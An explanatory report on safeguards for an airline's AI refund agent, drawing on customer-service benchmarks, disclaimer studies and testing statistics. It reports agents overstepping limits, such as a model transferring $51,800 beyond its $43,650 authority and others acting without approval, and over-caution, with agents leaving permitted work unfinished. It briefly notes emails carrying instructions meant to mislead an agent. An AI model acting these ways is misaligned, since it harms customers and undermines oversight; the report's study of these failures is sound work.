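When the airline moves its refund agent from the call centre to the app, it needs another way to do each job that a competent employee did there.

| What a competent employee does | What could do the job in the app |
|---|---|
| Spots a wrong answer | Answers drawn from the current policy; software that calculates amounts and eligibility |
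| Knows the exceptions | A written list of exceptions, and a person for cases outside it |
| Withholds bad advice | Refusal when no source applies; limits on what the agent can pay or cancel |
| Asks for missing facts | Structured questions, checked against the airline's records |
| Corrects mistakes | A transcript, a promise to honour the agent's answers, and compensation |
| Reports faults | Full logs and random audits |

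Software does some of these jobs better than an employee, especially arithmetic, but it is much worse at noticing that a passenger has left something out.

### Answers from the current policy

An employee spots a wrong answer by comparing it with the rules. The nearest substitute is to make the agent look up the airline's current policy and answer from it. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in *τ-Knowledge*. They gave agents 97 customer-service tasks, such as replacing a lost card, at an imaginary bank with 698 documents about its products and procedures. The best agent that could search the documents completed 25.5% of the tasks, compared with about 2% for agents that couldn't see them.

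Finding the right text was only part of the difficulty. When the researchers supplied exactly the documents each task required, the best score was only 39.7%. In one task, a customer wanted the highest savings rate, and many agents recommended an account that paid a bonus to holders of a certain credit card, although another account paid more. Newer models do considerably better, and an airline's refund rules are much shorter than 698 documents, but an agent can still misapply the right rule after it has been given the text.

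The policy text can also help the passenger check the answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people use AI advice. People tended to rely less on wrong answers when those answers cited sources, which make checking easier. Explanations alone could make people rely more on an answer, whether it was right or wrong, perhaps because they made the answer feel complete.

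Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct policy, but Moffatt still lost money. An airline could do better by printing, next to the answer, the rule and facts the agent used, for example "Membership: none. Insurance: none. Cabin: economy." A silver member would immediately see that the membership entry was wrong, even without having heard of the voucher.

### Fixed rules for money and eligibility

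Ordinary software can calculate the voucher from the number of people on the booking and the passenger's status, insurance and cabin. The agent would then only explain the result. The airline could also run the calculation after every cancellation and show passengers what it owes them before they ask. This would prevent most missing vouchers, but the airline would have to drop its rule against volunteering compensation.

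It is risky to let an agent calculate credits and fees itself. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) had four leading models attempt each of 50 tasks eight times at two simulated banks. In one task, the agent had to credit a customer for two returns and charge a processing fee for each. In 27 of 32 attempts, the agent subtracted the fees from the credits and then charged them again. In 23 of those, the customer ended up $344.20 short. Software that calculated the credits and fees together would have avoided the error.

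Instructions to wait for approval didn't always work either. Rupawalla examined nine tasks in which agents needed approval for a payment or similar action. In 41 of the 188 attempts in which they acted, three of the four models had no approval or used a different amount from the one approved. The fourth model did neither in the 67 attempts in which it acted. In one case, Gemini 4 Argon transferred $51,800 after reading that a new request was still pending, when it had authority for only $43,650. A payment system that releases money only when it finds a matching approval would stop such transfers whichever model the bank used.

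People also make mistakes when they write fixed rules. τ-bench, a customer-service test, includes 50 airline tasks with answer keys, but Princeton HAL's public leaderboard, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps only 26 of them. Some of the discarded tasks had answer keys that broke the airline's policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel flights that the policy didn't allow it to cancel. If an airline's software contained a mistake like that, it would give every affected passenger the same wrong information, so a second person should check each rule against the policy.

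### Missing facts and missing sources

Agents often guess what an unclear request means, where an employee would ask the caller. Shi and colleagues attributed about 23% of the failures they analysed to inefficient searching and unwarranted assumptions. For instance, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the question was about credit cards. In about 4% of failures, the agent believed the customer without checking. One customer claimed the bank had approved all their disputes, and many agents went ahead with the credits although the bank's system had just shown a dispute still under review.

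Agents also have trouble recognising when they lack what they need. CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard* ranks models on tasks for an in-car assistant. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded three times in a row on 80% of ordinary tasks, but on only 46% of tasks with ambiguous requests and 48% of tasks where a necessary tool or piece of information was missing. GPT-5 did worse on ordinary tasks (66%) but better when something was missing (60%). An airline therefore can't judge from an agent's success on routine refunds whether it will refuse when it should.

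The app can ask for the most important facts in a fixed order: whether the airline cancelled or delayed the flight, whether the passenger still wants to travel, and whether staff promised anything. It should look up membership and insurance itself. The passenger also needs a way to add other facts, because fixed questions can miss the one that matters, as the US tax authority's online tool did for the swimmer's parents.

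For refusals, the airline can require every answer about money to cite a passage of current policy. If the agent finds none, the app passes the passenger to an employee. This rule catches answers that have no source, but not answers where the agent has misread the source.

### Whether disclaimers work

A notice that AI can make mistakes is much cheaper than these safeguards, but it protects a passenger only if they read it, doubt the particular answer that is wrong, and can find the right one.

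The strongest evidence in favour of disclaimers comes from Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They paid 400 people in the US to answer two logic questions from a law-school admission test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants first answered on their own, then answered again after seeing good or bad advice from GPT-4o. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem.

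On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder resisted harmful advice 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those who didn't. They also used helpful advice slightly more often, though that difference could be due to chance. On the jar task, the reminder had less effect, and most of the differences could also be due to chance. Bo and colleagues also cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer made students rely less on a chatbot's wrong guidance.

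These participants were better able to spot bad advice than an airline passenger would be, because they had already worked out their own answer and the logic questions contained everything they needed to check the advice. Even so, those who saw the reminder followed harmful advice 44% of the time. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see constantly. If the airline's agent is right 98% of the time, its passengers will nearly always find the warning unnecessary.

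Other experiments have found little or no effect. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 people a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, with or without a disclaimer about its uncertain training data. The disclaimer didn't significantly change how much people trusted the chatbot or believed the information. The information was correct, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether a disclaimer would protect anyone from an error. *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), an undergraduate thesis, tested three strengths of warning on more than 900 people who asked a chatbot about a legal problem. It reports no significant reduction in trust or reliance, although the stronger warnings had modest, inconclusive effects.

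Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one experiment, the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" notice didn't change how medical students used the chatbot's advice on diagnoses. In another, a measure that focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims. A warning could even backfire. Todkar's *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that some people took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, but the study is weak evidence because it had only 52 participants.

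More specific warnings look more promising. In an experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an imaginary AI search engine. When its answers opened with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which people spotted more errors after reading a description of where the AI tended to fail. Respondents to a survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) preferred direct advice to check the results over vague statements that AI can be inaccurate. The survey measured preferences, which may differ from what makes people check.

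The airline could replace its general disclaimer with a line such as "We have no membership number for you. If you have one, add it here." The passenger then has one fact to check and knows the correct answer.

### When to pass a passenger to an employee

A button for reaching a person helps passengers who suspect a problem, and EU rules effectively require one for some financial contracts. For passengers who don't suspect a problem, the app has to detect when an employee should take over.

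The simplest method is to hand the conversation to an employee whenever the agent reports low confidence. Princeton HAL's leaderboard includes a measure of how well this would work: how often an agent was more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed. Guessing would score 50%. In the March 2026 results for the airline tasks, the 13 agents scored between 42% and 75%, and the most accurate agent scored 68%. That agent's average stated confidence was close to its success rate, but that doesn't help much to identify which conversations are going wrong.

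Agents may also be bad at deciding when to pass work on. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on data analysis in several stages, and in some tasks the right decision is to divert the work instead of carrying on or stopping. Of the 13 agents, 11 didn't get any of these tasks completely right three times in a row, and the best did so on 11% of them. Customer service may be easier, but an airline shouldn't assume that an agent that handles refunds well will also leave them to someone else when it should.

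The airline can instead hand a conversation over to an employee when it observes a set trigger, such as a refund above $200, a passenger who disputes the membership record or asks the same question twice, or any mention of a promise by staff or a death. Some of these triggers need a language model to recognise them, but the airline can set them in advance and test each one.

If the agent handed over 5% of 500,000 conversations a year, employees would take on 25,000 cases. At six minutes each, these would take 2,500 hours, or the work of roughly one and a half full-time employees. That is a modest cost for an airline of this size, but the employees must be available when passengers need them. They also need the transcript, so that passengers don't have to start again, and the authority to overrule the agent, so that they can correct wrong answers.

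### The harm from refusing too much

A wrong promise is riskier for an airline than an unhelpful refusal, because a passenger can quote the promise in a complaint. But a passenger who asks about compensation and gets no answer may lose the same $400 as one who gets a wrong answer.

In the *Bank-World* tasks without a simulated colleague, agents reached the right main decision in 574 attempts but failed to complete the required actions in 173 of them, or 30%. Over-caution explains only some of these failures, but Rupawalla does describe agents that protected confidential information and left permitted work unfinished. These agents would get full marks on a safety test that counted only forbidden actions, and so would an agent that refused every request.

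Suppose the airline adds a filter that stops the agent from answering in 10% of its 500,000 conversations, including half of the 10,000 in which it would have been wrong. The filter blocks 5,000 wrong answers and 45,000 right ones. If employees take over all 50,000 conversations, most of these passengers still get help, but this takes the employees about 5,000 hours. If the chat ends instead, nine passengers lose a right answer for every one who avoids a wrong answer.

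That could be worthwhile before the agent cancels a family's holiday, since the passengers may not get their seats back, but it makes little sense for a question about baggage. The airline should set a separate level of caution for each kind of request, and count a refusal as an error if the agent could have answered from the policy. GOV.UK Chat, for comparison, left about one in eight questions within its scope unanswered.

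### Transcripts, promises and compensation

An employee who discovers that they misinformed a passenger can call the passenger back. If the app's agent gives a wrong answer, the airline can contact the passenger to correct it only if it has kept a record of the answer and the facts it was based on. Sending the passenger a dated copy would also give them proof of the answer, as Moffatt's screenshot did.

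The airline could also promise to honour what its agent tells passengers about their own bookings. Suppose the agent promises too much in 2,500 of 500,000 conversations, by an average of $100. Honouring these promises would cost $250,000, or 50 cents per conversation. The airline can budget for that more easily than one passenger can absorb an unexpected bill, and it would have a financial reason to correct the agent. It would need to cap the amount and exclude people who deliberately trick the agent. No trials have shown how passengers or airlines would respond, so the first cap should probably be low.

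On its own, the promise could make the airline prefer an agent that says no, and it doesn't help passengers who never hear about a voucher. When the airline discovers that the agent has been misreading silver status, it should search its logs for everyone affected and pay them without waiting for claims. If the flaw affected one conversation in 5,000, the airline would owe 100 passengers a total of $40,000 in vouchers. A call centre could rarely find so many of its past mistakes, because few employees keep a full record of what they told each caller.

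### Testing the same request repeatedly

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its outcomes are independent, the chance that eight customers with the same request all get the right result is 0.9^8, or about 43%. But an agent could also average 90% by always failing on one type of request in ten and always succeeding on the rest, and then that chance is 90%. An average score can't distinguish these two agents, so the airline has to run each test several times.

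The τ-bench family of tests, from the customer-service AI company Sierra, made this kind of testing popular. The first version, *τ-bench*, came out in 2024. A later one, *τ²-Bench*, is the source of the airline's compensation rules. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written policy while it looks up and changes records. The original airline test has 500 imaginary customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, according to *CAST* (2026). The software grades each attempt by comparing the final database with the only outcome that the rules and the customer's wishes allow, so an agent that cancels the wrong flight fails even if it was polite. The latest version, τ³-bench, adds the banking tasks from *τ-Knowledge* and tests of spoken conversations.

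The family's measure of consistency is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has 28 possible pairs of attempts, and in 15 of them it succeeds both times, so its pass^2 is 54%. Testers then average this over all tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the formula requires attempts that don't affect one another, so testers must reset the database between attempts. Otherwise a refund issued in the first attempt could change the right answer in the second.

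A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@2 is 96%. Pass@k can suit an internal agent, because an employee who recognises a bad answer can ask again. Passengers usually can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so pass^k is the relevant measure for them.

The two measures can differ widely for the same model. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a test of 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. The model Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 94% of the tasks, but its estimated chance of succeeding all 20 times was 18%.

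Consistency has improved in some newer models. In the same test, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46% of single attempts and had a 12% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 58% and 47%. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts these customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, uses the ratio between such figures to measure robustness. By that measure, GPT-5.2 kept about a quarter of its single-attempt performance and GPT-6 Astra kept 80%. These results are more encouraging than those in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which compared 15 models earlier in the year and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose.

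Scores on the banking tasks have risen too. The best result in *τ-Knowledge* in March 2026 was 25.5% on a single attempt, and no agent had more than a 13.4% chance of succeeding four times in a row. Sierra later put the best single-attempt score at about 37%. By the start of December, Qwen3.8 Max led with 51.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. These tasks are deliberately hard, so a real bank's customers would see a higher success rate. An agent that fails about half of these tasks still shouldn't handle similar requests without further safeguards.

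*Bank-World* shows why an airline might choose an agent with a slightly lower average success rate. Each agent attempted 25 tasks eight times each, working with a simulated bank employee. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 44% of attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 42.5%. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, Opus would have succeeded all eight times on about 0.1% of tasks. It did so on two of the 25 tasks (8%), and Sol did so on five (20%). Sol also failed all eight times on 11 tasks, compared with seven for Opus.

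Sol's failures would be easier to manage, because tests can identify the requests it always gets wrong and the airline can send those to employees. Opus sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on 16 tasks, so testing each one once could easily have missed the problem. However, a consistent failure harms everyone who makes that request until the airline finds it.

### How many tests are enough

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that no widely accepted standard exists for how much testing an agent needs. Statistics can at least give a minimum. If an agent makes an error in a share p of conversations, the chance that n random tests contain no errors is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p close to 3/n. By this "rule of three", a tester who finds no errors in n random tests can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n.

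To protect each conversation as well as the earlier call centre did, the app's agent needed an error rate below 0.67%. The airline would need about 450 tests without an error to show this. To match the call centre's total number of uncaught errors, the agent needed a rate below about 0.013%, which would take about 22,500 tests without an error to show. If an employee spent five minutes checking each test, the checking would take 1,875 hours, or roughly a year's work.

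A good agent can easily fail this test. An agent with a true error rate of 0.33%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 450 tests without an error. The airline can allow one error if it runs about 710 tests. It should set the number of tests and allowed errors beforehand, because otherwise it could keep adding tests until the agent passed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly recommends that firms set minimum acceptable results before they start.

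The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of what passengers ask. Testing 450 rewordings of one baggage question shows very little about how the agent answers questions about vouchers. Even a random sample of 450 would contain only four or five voucher questions if these made up 1% of conversations, so the airline would need to test a separate set of 450 voucher questions to show that those answers meet the same standard.

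An agent with a low error rate can also still cause a rare disaster. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average. The airline should test separately for payments to the wrong person and for access to other people's bookings, including by deliberately trying to cause them. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests covered requirements such as security, privacy and performance.

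### Testing with people who don't know the rules

The airline's staff make poor stand-ins for passengers because they know which facts matter and can recognise a strange answer. Simulated customers have a similar weakness. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs don't capture differences in expertise, local expressions or badly worded questions. τ-trait, another extension of τ-bench, partly addresses this by giving the simulated customers more varied personalities. But Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients got much better results from medical chatbots than real people did.

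The choice of lay testers also matters. In an experiment described in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 199 people answered questions with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to find the right answer, and digitally literate people were more likely to find it. A test with confident young volunteers could therefore miss errors that would mislead other passengers.

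Lay testers should have realistic bookings and a reason to care about the outcome. Afterwards, the airline should ask the testers what they think it owes them and what they plan to do next. If the agent mentioned a voucher in its fourth paragraph and the tester didn't notice, the agent has failed the test, even if the transcript looks correct.

Satisfaction scores cannot replace checks on accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who used an AI search tool reported a better experience even when their decisions were less accurate. Pan and colleagues found that 75% of the teams they studied used no formal benchmark and relied instead on expert feedback or A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system with real users. An A/B test that measures only satisfaction could favour the version that users like more, even if its answers are less accurate.

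### Random audits after launch

Testing can't cover every situation, and the agent may change afterwards. Pan and colleagues report that new models can break existing agents, so some teams keep old models running alongside the new ones. The airline should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the policy.

In the call centre, an alert employee would notice a new fault and report it. The app has no such employee, so the airline can have a reviewer check 500 randomly chosen conversations each month against the booking and the policy. If the reviewer finds ten errors, the true error rate is probably between about 1% and 3.6%. Complaints can't provide such an estimate because they miss most errors. The reviewer should also check a separate random sample of refusals and of answers saying the airline owed nothing, because passengers are especially unlikely to contest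 these.

Reviewers need more than the chat because, as Huo and colleagues argue, many failures are visible only in the full record of the agent's steps, including the tools it used and the data it received. For example, an agent may tell two passengers that they will get only their fare back, and be right about one but wrong about the other because it misread a membership number. The record should also include payments that the agent attempted and the software blocked. Blocked payments lose no money, but a sudden increase in them suggests that something has gone wrong.

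A second AI model could screen all 500,000 conversations and flag suspicious ones. In *Bank-World*, two models from different companies agreed on about 97% of grading decisions. Rupawalla cautions that this doesn't prove the grades are right, since both models could make the same mistake. Human reviewers should therefore also sample conversations that the screening model did not flag.

### The refund agent in the call centre and in the app

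The table shows how these safeguards apply to both versions of the refund agent. The $200 limit and the test counts come from the earlier examples, and a real airline would choose its own.

| | Agent in the call centre | Agent in the app |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | Reads the booking for the current call and proposes a refund, which the employee issues | Reads only the logged-in passenger's booking and pays refunds of up to $200 that the software has calculated |
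| **Notice** | Shows the employee the membership record and the rule before its recommendation | Makes clear that it is an AI, and shows the rule and facts it used with a way to correct them |
| **Review** | The employee checks each answer and has time to do so | Software checks eligibility and amounts; employees decide large refunds and disputed cases |
| **Testing** | Employees use the agent on practice calls that include planted errors | Repeated attempts, at least 450 random tests without an error, and trials with lay users |
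| **Monitoring** | The share of planted errors that staff catch, audits of live calls, and a log of the records the agent opens | Monthly random audits, with extra checks on refusals, and alerts for unusual refunds |
| **Redress** | The employee corrects the error and reports it, and the airline contacts other passengers affected | A dated transcript, honoured promises, automatic payment when the airline finds a flaw, and an employee who can overrule the agent |

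The call-centre version needs more effort to keep staff checking its answers. Planting errors in practice calls would help, because an employee who takes 50 calls a day meets only about one real error a day and may never find out about it. No passenger would hear the planted errors. After 100 of them, the airline could replace the assumed 70% catch rate with one measured to within about nine percentage points. Employees may pay more attention when they know that a call is practice, so the airline should compare the result with audits of live calls.

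Screen design can also encourage checking. In another part of their experiment, Bo and colleagues gave some participants advice that led towards an answer without stating it. On the logic questions, they resisted harmful advice 63% of the time, compared with 44% for people who saw the answer. But they needed more time, and on the jars they were less likely to use helpful advice. For large refunds, where mistakes are expensive, the airline might therefore have the agent show only the facts and the rule. For routine refunds, the agent could state its conclusion. The airline could also use the traffic-light cues that helped physicians resist planted errors.

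The internal agent in the call centre also needs tighter limits on access, since the airline may otherwise let it read every booking because any passenger might ring. The app's agent needs only one passenger's booking at a time, and the airline can restrict the internal agent in the same way by opening a booking to it only when an employee takes that passenger's call. If the internal agent also reads passengers' emails, it shouldn't be able to send messages or change bookings without the employee's approval, because an email could contain instructions meant to mislead it.

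The app also depends on the safeguards in the call centre. When the app passes a $600 refund to an employee, the employee will probably consult the internal agent, which may run on the same model and repeat any mistake the app made. The employee's screen should therefore show the booking and the policy but hide both agents' answers until the employee has entered a decision.
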